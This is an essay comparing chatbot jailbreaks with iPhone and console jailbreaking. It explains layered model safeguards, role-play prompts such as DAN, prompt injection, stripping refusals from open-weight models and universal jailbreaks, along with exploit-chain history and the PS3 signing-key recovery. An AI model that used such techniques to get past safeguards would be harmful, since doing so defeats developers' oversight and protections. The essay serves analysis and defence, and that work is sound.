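# Why language models are still jailbroken, and whether the problem can be solved as it was for the iPhone

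## What jailbreaking means for a phone and for a chatbot

Jailbreaking means getting around the limits that a maker built into a device or program. The word became common through the iPhone, whose owners jailbroke it to remove Apple's limits on what software it would run. Since 2022, people have also used the word for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak of a model is an input that makes it produce something its developer meant it to refuse.

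In March 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compared jailbreaking a chatbot to jailbreaking an iPhone in episode 367 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Sam Altman* (2023). Fridman had asked how OpenAI could keep people from jailbreaking GPT-4, which it had released six days earlier. Altman recalled that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone when he was young (the first one, he thought), and said it was strange to be on the other side. He said OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control over how its models behave, "within some very broad bounds". In his view, people jailbroke models because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them that control, and the more it solved that problem, "the less need there'll be for jailbreaking". Fridman compared this to music piracy leading to Spotify. Altman replied that "people don't really jailbreak iPhones that much anymore",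 because it had become harder and because "you can just do a lot of stuff now".

Altman made two claims here: that people who can already do what they want have less need of a jailbreak, and that jailbreaks become harder to make. He applied the first to both phones and models but the second only to iPhones, so his remark doesn't support the view that models will become as hard to jailbreak as iPhones. Earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had said that there would be more jailbreaks of models for a long time, and that OpenAI would keep learning about them. He also expected people outside OpenAI to be more creative than the company and all the red-teamers (authorised testers who try to break a system's safeguards) it could hire.

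### One word for two acts

Someone who jailbreaks a phone has the phone in their hands and runs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the system to do what the maker did not allow. The exploit changes the phone so that it will run software Apple never approved, often until the next system update.

Jailbreaking a language model leaves the model unchanged. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the attacker only sends it text, an image or a file. A successful jailbreak gets the attacker one answer, or the answers in one conversation. The next conversation starts with all the safeguards in place, so the attacker has to use the trick again, and by then the developer may have seen it.

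Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the term borrowed from phones "only loosely apt" and prefers the older image of a prisoner escaping a cell. It argues that every restriction on a model comes down to words guarding words. This overstates it a little, since developers train much of the restriction into the model and its filters from examples, without writing it out as a rule. Phone jailbreaks do differ, though, because they usually depend on a particular mistake in code that an engineer can find and correct. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, grants that no software is free of such flaws either, but adds that they are more straightforward to find and patch than chatbot jailbreaks.

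Sources also differ on whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak. In *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Sweta Kumari defines a jailbreak as an attempt to make a model ignore its developer's safety rules. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which she cites, counts only techniques that make the safeguards fail. Microsoft's definition is more helpful, because anyone can attempt a jailbreak and we learn little about a model from attempts alone.

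### One request on its way through

A supermarket might build a cooking chatbot on a large language model and forbid it to discuss desserts, but a customer might want a recipe for custard tart.

The first safeguard is access control, which determines which accounts can use which model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for the general public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Similarly, the supermarket could give its own pastry chefs an assistant without the dessert rule.

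When a cooking chatbot's customer presses "send", the software puts a system prompt in front of their message. This is a block of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees, such as to help with cooking but not discuss desserts. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 to treat system prompts with a lot of authority, but that authority comes from training. The model receives the system prompt and the customer's request as one run of text with markers between the parts, and nothing like a computer's file permissions prevents the later words from outweighing the earlier ones.

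A classifier, a separate automated filter that is usually a smaller AI system, also checks the request and can block it before the model answers. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice when the filter blocks a request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Developers often set the filter to block more than it needs to. The supermarket's filter might block questions about pancake batter, since pancakes can be dinner or pudding. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests blocked this way the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Refusing a customer who wants savoury pancakes is a false positive, which the supermarket accepts so that fewer pudding questions get through.

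If the request passes the filter, the model may still decline it, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its simplest form, which Altman described to Fridman, developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and feed their preferences back into the model. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests tend to do so, but not with complete consistency. Kumari explains that the training may not cover every way of framing a request, and that because a model's outputs vary, a prompt that fails once may get a different result when someone changes or repeats it.

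Classifiers check the answer as well as the question. Checking the answer matters because a customer can ask for a custard tart without using the word "custard" or "tart", but a usable recipe has to mention the pastry and the custard somewhere.

In the last layer of defense, the developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse, and can then close accounts or retrain the filters. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days for this purpose, and writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Monitoring can't take back instructions a customer has already read, but it shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working.

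In this arrangement, which security engineers call defence in depth, several imperfect safeguards are stacked so that an attacker must defeat all of them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards both in the model and in the system around it, and describes the practice as nascent, with known limitations. Many deployed models have only some of the layers.

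### What a jailbreak is not

In a prompt injection, malicious instructions are hidden in outside content that the assistant reads. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to summarise a recipe from a website whose owner has hidden a line telling any AI that reads the page to recommend a certain brand of pan. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, measures how systems respond to such instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who had up to 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Some of the techniques resemble those of jailbreaking; Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warned of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. But in an injection the user is the victim, so Altman's demand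 claim doesn't apply, because giving the customer more control doesn't change the website owner's motives.

Altering an open-weight model requires no clever input. The developer of such a model lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers that training produced. Someone with a copy can train the refusals out of it and run the result on their own machine, where the only filters and monitoring are the ones they choose to install. This is the closest equivalent to the iPhone jailbreak, since the owner makes a lasting change to something in their possession. Altman predicted this in 2023, telling Fridman that capable open-source models with few or no safety controls were certain to exist soon.

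Users can also get an assistant to leak its system prompt. A customer who gets it to recite "do not discuss desserts" has learned the rule but has not made the assistant break it. The leak might help in planning a jailbreak, and some companies would rather keep their instructions private. Anthropic excludes such leaks from its jailbreak scheme and publishes its own system prompts.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

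If a customer finds a phrasing that gets the custard tart, but the same approach fails for brownies, ice cream and everything else, that is a narrow jailbreak. A technique that works for almost any dessert is a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also has a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which only gets into the safety margin. An example is a customer who gets pancake batter, which isn't a dessert but which the filter had blocked out of caution.

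Organizations define universal jailbreaks differently, so a count of them means little without the definition used. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a technique scores zero for scope if it works for one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it, and three if it works, without redesign, in at least two entirely unrelated categories of attack. A technique that succeeded on half of the harmful requests in each of two unrelated categories might therefore get the top score for scope on the Forum's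 scale and still fall well short of FAR.AI's threshold.

Breadth matters mainly because serious misuse tends to take several steps. Anthropic points out that a broader jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them, while a narrow one leaves the attacker stuck partway. But a narrow jailbreak is enough for an attacker who wants only what it unlocks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous.

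### The first role-play prompts

The first jailbreaks to reach a wide public were role-play prompts, in which the user asked the model to speak as a character not bound by the rules and then put the forbidden request to that character. These prompts could work because developers had trained the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and the prompt used the first behavior to get around the second. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following March Fridman could mention one of these prompts to Altman by its nickname, DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and expect him to know it. He also mentioned token smuggling, a class of tricks that disguises forbidden words. Users shared the prompts openly, often for fun; Fridman spoke of the hilarity that ensued. Altman called OpenAI's refusals at that time early and imperfect, and said he disliked the feeling of being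 "scolded by a computer".

### Three standards for "solved"

People who argue about whether jailbreaking can be solved often mean different things by "solved", and much of the disagreement goes away once they define it. The word can refer to at least three standards.

1. The absence standard: no jailbreak exists. Whatever anyone types, the model never produces what its developer set it to refuse.
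2. The cost standard: finding a jailbreak costs nearly every attacker more than it is worth to them.
3. The demand standard: few people want a jailbreak in the first place.

Hardly anyone expects a model to meet the absence standard soon. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and its statement on the government directive adds that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. Anthropic's view carries somewhat less weight because the government has just restricted its product over a reported jailbreak, which gives the company a strong reason to want a lower standard. But *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a security group that has run public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, also accepts that determined attackers can jailbreak a model's guardrails and that the guardrails offer limited long-term protection. Ordinary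 software doesn't meet the absence standard either, so it would be odd to cite the iPhone as a reason to hold models to it.

Anthropic says it is aiming for the cost standard, under which jailbreaks should be either narrow or very expensive to produce. Altman's remark that iPhones had become harder to jailbreak also fits this standard. Applying it requires knowing what a jailbreak costs to find and roughly what it is worth, which varies greatly between attackers. A bored student gives up after an evening, while a state intelligence service might pay a great deal for a universal jailbreak of a model that is good at breaking into computers. The cost can also collapse once someone publishes a working technique, because everyone else can then use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

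Altman's other claim, that control removes the need to jailbreak, is about the demand standard. A system could meet that standard and still be quite easy to break, because nobody bothers to try. It also matters who still wants a jailbreak. The supermarket could end nearly all interest in jailbreaking its assistant by allowing desserts. But it would not drop a rule against explaining how to poison a dinner guest, so the rare customer who wanted that explanation would keep trying to get it.

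## How iPhone jailbreaking was closed down

iPhone jailbreakers worked in public and left a long record, so we can check Altman's two reasons for their decline, harder targets and more capable phones, against the dates and ask which took effect first.

### From a website to almost nothing

The first iPhone, released in 2007, had no App Store and no apps from outside Apple. It lacked even a simple game like Snake, according to iDrop News' *Jailbreak Pioneers Say Jailbreaking Is Officially Dead*. *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* (Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant, 2017) reports that hackers posted step-by-step instructions for jailbreaking the phone that same year, and that millions of people used the jailbreaks that followed. One of these, JailbreakMe, was a website that jailbroke a phone when its owner visited the page. Many owners then used Cydia, Jay Freeman's alternative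 to the App Store, which carried apps that Apple wouldn't approve and "tweaks", small add-ons that change how the system looks or works.

Google searches for jailbreaking spiked in 2010 and peaked in 2012, according to a graph in vale.rocks' *Ode to Gaolbreaking*. In those years a new jailbreak usually came out soon after each new version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Jailbreaks then began to take longer. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write in *The History of iOS Exploits* that since iOS 9, released in 2015, almost all public jailbreaks have worked only on outdated versions. One exception came in May 2020, when a group called unc0ver released a jailbreak a week after Apple released iOS 13.5, according to Sophos' *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (2021).

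The biggest exception was checkm8, an exploit published in 2019 for every iPhone from the 4S to the X. It attacks the boot ROM, the first code an iPhone runs when it powers on. Apple builds this code into the chip and can't change it afterwards, so no update can fix those phones. But checkm8 was less convenient than the old tools. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) explains that owners have to connect the phone to a computer after every restart, and that on the iPhone 8 and X they also have to turn off the passcode and face recognition. The iPhone XS, released a year before checkm8, was immune. Apple eventually stopped offering new versions of iOS for the vulnerable phones, and iOS 17, released in 2023, doesn't run on any of them.

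On newer phones, the last public jailbreaks for several years were for iOS 15 and 16. The researcher Linus Henze published an unfinished iOS 15 jailbreak for developers, and Lars Fröder turned it into Dopamine, a tool for ordinary owners. A version for iOS 16 was possible only after the security company Kaspersky published its findings on Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign whose exploits included one that jailbreakers had lacked.

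No jailbreak followed for iOS 17 or 18. In *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025*, Fröder's (2025) slide on when one would arrive read "Eta never?". iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, by a writer who had used jailbroken devices for 15 years, called jailbreaking "officially a thing of the past".

Both were too pessimistic. On 7 August 2026, Fröder released Dopamine 3.0, which included the first jailbreak for iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) puts this at 326 days after iOS 26 came out. But the jailbreak works only on the first two releases of iOS 26, and the only iPhones it supports are the iPhone 11 range (2019) and the second-generation SE (2020). For the iPhone 12 to 15, public tools stop at iOS 17.3.1, released in early 2024. iClarified lists no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16 or 17. Owners usually can't get around this by installing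 an older version of iOS, because Apple stops approving old versions soon after it replaces them.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

When an iPhone starts, it goes through a chain of checks called secure boot. The boot ROM checks that Apple has signed the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the kernel is running. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the phone's memory and hardware.

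Once the phone is on, the kernel will start a program only if the program came with iOS, came from the App Store, or carries a certificate that Apple issued to a developer. Fröder calls this check, known as code signing, the main thing a jailbreak has to bypass. A sandbox also limits each app to its own files and a list of permissions, so an attacker who takes over a single app gains very little. Because the kernel enforces both, jailbreakers have concentrated on the kernel.

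At first this was fairly easy. Until about 2011, a jailbreaker who gained administrator rights could switch the checks off in the system's settings, according to Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who use a table by the researcher Jonathan Levin. Apple removed that option, and jailbreakers began to rewrite the kernel. From 2016, Apple built defences against this into the phone's chips.

| Defence | First iPhone with the hardware | What an attacker can no longer do | What attackers did next |
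|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Integrity Protection | iPhone 7 (2016) | Rewrite the kernel's code after startup | Changed the kernel's data instead |
| Pointer Authentication Codes | iPhone XS (2018) | Divert a program by altering the addresses it jumps to | Looked for a separate bypass, or for attacks that didn't need one |
| Page Protection Layer | iPhone XS (2018) | Approve new code just by controlling the kernel | Reused a bypass from Operation Triangulation |
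| Secure Page Table Monitor | iPhone 13 (2021), in use from iOS 17 | Do the same by attacking the Page Protection Layer, which it replaces | Published a bypass that works up to iOS 17.3.1 |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | iPhone 17 (2025) | Exploit most memory errors | Demonstrated a jailbreak in October 2026, without releasing it |

Apple's *Operating system integrity* explains how these work. Under Kernel Integrity Protection, the part of the chip that manages memory blocks any change to the kernel's code once the phone has started. Jailbreakers could still make the kernel run its own code in a harmful order by changing the stored addresses that determine which code the processor runs next. Pointer authentication makes this much harder. The chip uses a secret key to add a short signature to each address, and checks the signature before using the address. If an attacker has changed the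 address, the signature no longer matches and the program stops.

Apple designed the Page Protection Layer to limit what attackers can do after they take over the kernel. Only this small layer may change the records that determine which areas of memory hold approved code, so an attacker who controls the rest of the kernel still can't approve their own code. The Secure Page Table Monitor does the same job with more privileges than the kernel has. It leaves decisions about which code may run to a separate component, so an attacker who compromises that component doesn't automatically compromise the monitor.

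With each addition, jailbreakers needed another exploit. iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren't released as frequently as they once were* explains that a single kernel exploit used to be enough. On the iPhone XS and later, a jailbreaker also needed ways past pointer authentication and the Page Protection Layer that worked on the same version of iOS. Because at least one of these was missing for iOS 16, a kernel exploit was public for some time before anyone could use it for a full jailbreak.

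The chain also made repairs easier for Apple, because fixing one link was enough to break a jailbreak. Often Apple didn't have to find that link itself. As Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki point out, a jailbreak for ordinary users has to be published, so Apple's engineers could download it too. Freeman told Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant in 2017 that jailbreaks used to work for months, but that Apple now blocked public ones immediately.

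### Memory Integrity Enforcement and its first year

Many exploits begin with a memory error, such as a program writing past the end of the block of memory it was given or using a block after releasing it. An attacker who can trigger an error like this may be able to put data where the program expects something else. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple announced in September 2025, is meant to stop this class of attack.

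It starts with software that sorts blocks of memory by purpose, which makes it harder for an attacker to put one kind of data in a place meant for another. Then the chip gives each small block a secret tag, which a program must present to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that spills over into the next block fails, and the system can shut the program down. When iOS reuses a block, it changes the tag, so the old tag no longer works.

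According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the company's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team took exploit chains that spyware makers had used against real iPhones and tried to rebuild them on the new system, but couldn't rebuild any, even by swapping in new flaws. The test was demanding, but Apple ran it on its own product and doesn't claim that the result makes the iPhone unbreakable. Its stated aim was to make spyware based on memory errors "immensely more expensive and difficult" to develop and maintain.

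Thirteen months later, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, researchers from the security firm Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro that had this protection. Their jailbreak survived a restart, unlike those made with Dopamine and the checkm8 tools. A week later they jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, fixed most of the flaws involved. On 3 November Calif showed another jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro, this time in Lockdown Mode, which disables many features to protect likely targets of spyware. That phone stayed jailbroken after an update to iOS 27.2, though The Geek's *Защита Apple не спасла* notes that nobody knows whether the method works on a phone already running that version. Calif has no plans to release a public tool.

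So Memory Integrity Enforcement hasn't stopped skilled professionals. It's hard to say how much work Calif needed to get past it, because the firm hasn't published the details. AI may be reducing that work. Calif has said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, helped it build an exploit against the same protection on a Mac in under a week. The firm also used AI for its iPhone work but hasn't said how, according to the Russian site iXBT's report *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026). A beginner would need longer than Calif did. Apple benefits from the same tools. In its notes for iOS 27.2, it credits Anthropic with three of the 163 fixes and OpenAI with four.

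### Where the jailbreakers went

Apple's hardening of the iPhone is the best documented cause of the decline, because we can date each defence and see which jailbreaks it delayed. Jailbreakers also blamed it at the time. In October 2022 Luca Todesco, one of the most admired of them, showed a slide at the Hexacon conference that read "Apple is seriously winning".

Money also drew people away, because once exploits became expensive, releasing one for free meant giving up a large sum. In 2017 a single iPhone flaw could sell for up to $1 million, iDrop News reported. By 2025 Apple was writing that the chains used in spyware, which combine several flaws, cost "millions of dollars". Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki say that a researcher who found a whole chain alone would sell it for millions, either to Apple or to a company that makes hacking tools. These figures don't show how fast prices rose, because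 the first is for one flaw and the later ones are for chains. Exploits became expensive largely because Apple made them hard to find, so price isn't really a separate cause.

Apple and the security firms also hired many of the people who made jailbreaks. Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant reported this in 2017. Apple later hired Henze, whose work Dopamine was built on, and CoolStar, who had led the team behind several rival jailbreaks. It's less clear how many jailbreaks this prevented. CoolStar had lost interest in the community before joining Apple, according to iDownloadBlog, and Fröder released Dopamine 3.0 even though he works for Cellebrite, which makes tools that police use to get data out of phones.

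The loss of new recruits may have mattered more. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that many of the best iPhone hackers taught themselves in the jailbreak community while still at school. As techniques became valuable, people stopped publishing them, and newcomers had much less to learn from. In their account, Henze was the last person known to have found a complete chain alone and published it.

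Jailbreakers then came to depend on the companies that had been outbidding them for flaws. TrollStore, Fröder's tool for permanently installing apps without Apple's approval, uses a flaw that the spyware maker Intellexa had exploited. Dopamine for iOS 16 used flaws from the Operation Triangulation attacks. In both cases, the flaws became public only after someone caught an attacker using them.

### Whether owners lost interest first

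Many people have also said that owners no longer needed to jailbreak. Freeman told Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant that a jailbreak used to bring "killer features" that were almost the reason to own the phone, but that by 2017 it brought only a small modification. The Next Web's *iPhone jailbreaking is pretty much over* (2017) mentions screen recording and widgets as features people once jailbroke their phones to get. *Ode to Gaolbreaking* adds dark mode and the freedom to put icons anywhere on the screen.

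Some of these features came too late to explain why interest began to fall after 2012. Apple added screen recording in 2017, dark mode in 2019 and free placement of icons in 2024. Earlier additions fit the dates better. Apple let users run several apps at once in 2010, then added a proper notification centre in 2011 and a panel of quick settings in 2013, all of which had been popular reasons to jailbreak. The App Store had already met the most basic demand, for third-party apps, when it opened in 2008.

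Searches started to fall while jailbreaking was still easy. iClarified calls the iOS 6 and 7 period, from 2012 to 2014, the "golden age" of one-click jailbreaks that survived a restart. No iPhone yet had any of the kernel defences in the table, and the writer at iDownloadBlog noticed releases slowing only around iOS 9, in 2015. So demand for jailbreaks probably began to fall two or three years before supply did.

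This evidence has an important weakness, though, because Google Trends shows searches for a topic as a share of all searches. The line would also fall if the number of jailbreakers stayed the same while other searches increased. As the iPhone spread beyond enthusiasts, jailbreakers would have become a smaller share of its owners even if none of them had given up. I would want a count of active Cydia users by year before calling the question settled.

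Whichever came first, the two declines then reinforced each other. Freeman described a "death spiral" in which fewer people jailbreak, so fewer developers write tweaks, so people have even less reason to jailbreak. Two major Cydia repositories closed in November 2017. When Dopamine 3.0 came out in 2026, a reader asked in the top-rated comment under MacRumors' report whether people were still jailbreaking at all.

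Some owners who still liked the idea of jailbreaking gave it up because they had to avoid updates to keep a jailbreak, and so went without new features and security fixes. iDownloadBlog describes owners who moved to iOS 16 for its features while it had no jailbreak, and others who lost their jailbreak when a faulty tweak forced them to restore the phone, which installed a newer version. It suggests keeping a second phone just for jailbreaking, which few people would bother to do. By 2017 Freeman himself had stopped recommending jailbreaks, partly because they made a phone easier for others to hack.

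The evidence that banking apps contributed to the decline of jailbreaking is thinner. Some of them refuse to run on a jailbroken phone, which would annoy owners who bank by phone. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki explain that security software can detect jailbreaks relatively easily because they change the whole device. But neither of iDownloadBlog's two long accounts of the decline mentions banking apps, so they were probably a minor cause.

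### What the law allowed

Jailbreaking a phone has been legal in the United States for most of the iPhone's life. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including iOS, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. The Librarian exempted phones in 2010 and tablets in 2015, and has renewed the phone exemption at each review since. The exemption protects owners who jailbreak their own phones, but it doesn't oblige Apple to make jailbreaking possible or to repair jailbroken phones.

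Interest peaked two years after the exemption and then fell while jailbreaking remained legal, so legal risk can't explain the decline, at least in the United States. Apple closed jailbreaking down with engineering, which the exemption did not prevent.

The European Union went further and, through its Digital Markets Act, required Apple to open the iPhone to alternative app stores. Apple has allowed them in the EU since March 2024. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the EU has partly opened the iPhone. Someone who only wants an app that the App Store won't carry may not need one any more. But Apple still checks apps from the alternative stores, and they still run in the sandbox, so they can't change the system as a tweak can. One MacRumors reader hoped that Dopamine 3.0 would allow "a real firewall", which a new app store doesn't provide.

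The European rules also came twelve years after searches peaked, too late to have caused the decline. They might reduce the remaining demand, but Dopamine 3.0 appeared more than two years after they took effect, so at least some developers still thought a jailbreak was worth making.

### Spyware and the meaning of "solved"

Spyware makers have never lost interest in breaking into iPhones. NSO Group, whose Pegasus software governments have used against journalists and activists, sells access to other people's phones, and no change Apple makes to iOS will reduce demand for that access. Apple's defences made such attacks more expensive, which kept them rare for years. When Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, it wrote that there had "never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone".

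That claim looks weaker after Coruna and DarkSword, two sets of exploits that came to light in 2026. Both started from a flaw in the phone's web browser, then escaped the browser's sandbox and attacked the kernel. Coruna worked on iOS 13 to 17 and DarkSword on iOS 18. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki count them among the very few documented mass attacks on iPhones, along with a 2019 campaign against Uyghurs. They argue that once rare and closely guarded exploit chains have leaked and become a commodity. Both work for iVerify, which sells software for detecting attacks on phones, and they spend much of their article arguing that Apple should let such software inspect more of the system. Their business gives them a reason to stress the danger, but it is still true that copying an exploit costs very little, even if developing it cost millions.

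Updates limit the damage, because both sets of exploits attacked versions older than iOS 26. But Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki report that a quarter of devices, a couple of hundred million by their estimate, still weren't running iOS 26 seven months after its release. Their owners' safety depended partly on old exploits staying secret.

The same leaks helped to revive public jailbreaking. Coruna allowed Dopamine to be extended to iOS 17.2.1, and the release notes for *opa334/Dopamine 3.0* describe one of its new exploits as a cleaner alternative to DarkSword. The notes credit individual developers with the new ways past Apple's memory protections, so hobbyists still contribute a good deal of skill. But on newer iPhones, according to the notes, the tool works only up to iOS 17.3.1 because there was no public way past the Secure Page Table Monitor in later versions.

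Hardware flaws have not disappeared either. In June 2026 a firm called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which attacks the boot ROM of the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) explains that the flaw is in the chip's USB controller and that no update can fix it. Together, checkm8 and usbliter8 leave every iPhone from the 4S to the 11 with a permanent weakness at the start of secure boot. However, an attacker needs the phone in hand, and usbliter8 does not affect chips from the iPhone 12 onwards. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) says owners' most effective remedy is to buy newer hardware.

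iPhone jailbreaking was never solved by the absence standard, but by the demand standard it largely was, for owners who wanted to customise their own phones. By the cost standard, the result depends on the attacker. An ordinary owner can't jailbreak a new iPhone in an evening, because no public tool exists and building one takes several rare exploits. A government with millions to spend can probably still buy a way in. In September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that it said may have been used in "an extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals". Easy, public jailbreaking of current phones has ended, but only for as long as Apple keeps fixing flaws faster than working exploits reach the public.

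## Game consoles and copy protection as further comparisons

Game consoles have much the same lock as the iPhone and run only software signed by the maker. Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens their whole business. Even so, the locks rarely held for long. Tony Chen, who worked on the Xbox One at Microsoft, points out in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that hackers had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games. He was explaining how the Xbox One had gone almost six years without being modified in this way.

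### How Microsoft built the Xbox One

Chen's team assumed that the console's owner was the attacker and could take it apart at home, whereas people who secure a PC usually assume that its owner is on their side. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises one of Chen's lectures, the team trusted only the main processor chip, because its parts were too small for anyone to alter at a reasonable cost. An owner could replace the hard drive, the disc drive or the memory with a device that imitated it, so the processor could not trust anything those components sent. After decrypting a game, for example, the processor encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in memory.

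A security processor controls how the console starts, and each stage checks the next, as on the iPhone. Each key is available only during the stage that needs it, so an attacker who takes over a later stage can't reach the earlier keys. The chip can also permanently burn out tiny links called fuses, which stops an owner from going back to an older software version with a known flaw.

Microsoft also planned for some of these parts to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that breaking one version of the system software doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The exception is the boot ROM, which Microsoft couldn't change after manufacture, so it kept that code very small and added random delays and repeated checks to make it harder to disrupt.

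According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed only to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. This is an example of the cost standard, because an owner who has to spend more than that on piracy might as well buy the games. But it works only if every owner has to pay, so a free tool that anyone could use would defeat it.

### Whether Developer Mode kept hackers away

Xbox One owners could also pay $19 to switch an ordinary console into Developer Mode and legally run whatever programs they liked, including emulators, which play games written for older machines. The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that this removed much of the motive for hacking. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) reports that parts of the Xbox community saw hacking as unnecessary.

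Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that retail games don't run in Developer Mode, so the mode was no use to pirates. The console's hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating systems and controls what they can do, keeps Developer Mode almost completely separate from the normal mode, according to the wiki Xbox One Research. Microsoft has kept the modes separate on later consoles. In April 2023 it blocked emulators in the normal mode of the Xbox Series X and S but still allowed them through paid developer access, Pure Xbox (2023) reported.

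Developer Mode can explain only part of the Xbox One's resistance to hacking, because Microsoft announced it on 30 March 2016, more than two years after the console went on sale (SiliconANGLE, *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit*, 2016). Hackers had broken the previous model, the Xbox 360, within a year. The Xbox One lasted longer than that before hobbyists had an approved way to run their own software on it, so its design was probably the main reason it went unhacked in the early years.

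The causes are harder to separate after 2016. The same blog post adds that nearly all of the Xbox One's games were also available on PC, so pirates could get them there. If so, hobbyists and pirates both had an easier option than attacking the console.

### The break in March 2026

The researcher Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the Xbox One in public at the RE//verse conference in March 2026, more than twelve years after the console's release. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes how he attacked the boot ROM by disturbing the processor's power supply at two precise moments, which made the processor skip a protection and then run his code. He had to build new tools to find out what the chip was doing.

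No update can fix this, but the damage is limited. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 console and is impractical for widespread use. By then Microsoft had been selling the console's successors for more than five years.

TechSpot (2026) calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. It may not have been the first breach overall, because 3mdeb says Chen described a group that had bought several consoles, scraped away the chip layer by layer and defeated its protections.

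### The PlayStation 3 and a repeated number

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, also gave owners a legal way to run their own programs. An option called OtherOS let them install Linux, a free operating system. Sony left it out of a slimmer model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with an update in April 2010. That August a company announced a USB device that let the console play copied games. In December the group fail0verflow presented a deeper break of the console's security at the Chaos Communication Congress, in *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010).

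Sony signed its software with private keys, and the console used matching public keys to check the signatures. The signing method, called ECDSA, needs a new random number for each signature, but Sony used the same one every time. Let *k* be the private key, *m* the random number and *e* a number computed from the file. The signature contains two numbers: *r*, which depends only on *m*, and *s*, which comes from this formula (in arithmetic that wraps around at a known limit):

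*s* = (*e* + *k* × *r*) / *m*

An attacker can read *r* and *s* and work out *e*, which leaves *k* and *m* unknown. A second signature normally adds a second equation but also a new *m*, so there are always too many unknowns. When *m* repeats, *r* stays the same too, and subtracting one equation from the other gives:

*m* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The attacker puts *m* back into the first formula and gets *k*. From then on they can sign their own software, and the console will accept it as Sony's.

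Sony could start using proper random numbers, but it couldn't make an exposed key secret again. It also couldn't update the two earliest loaders, which start the rest of the system, because each console stored them encrypted with its own key. Those loaders couldn't reject software that Sony had withdrawn. At the time of the talk, fail0verflow still lacked some keys, including the one for signing games, but said the console contained everything needed to get them.

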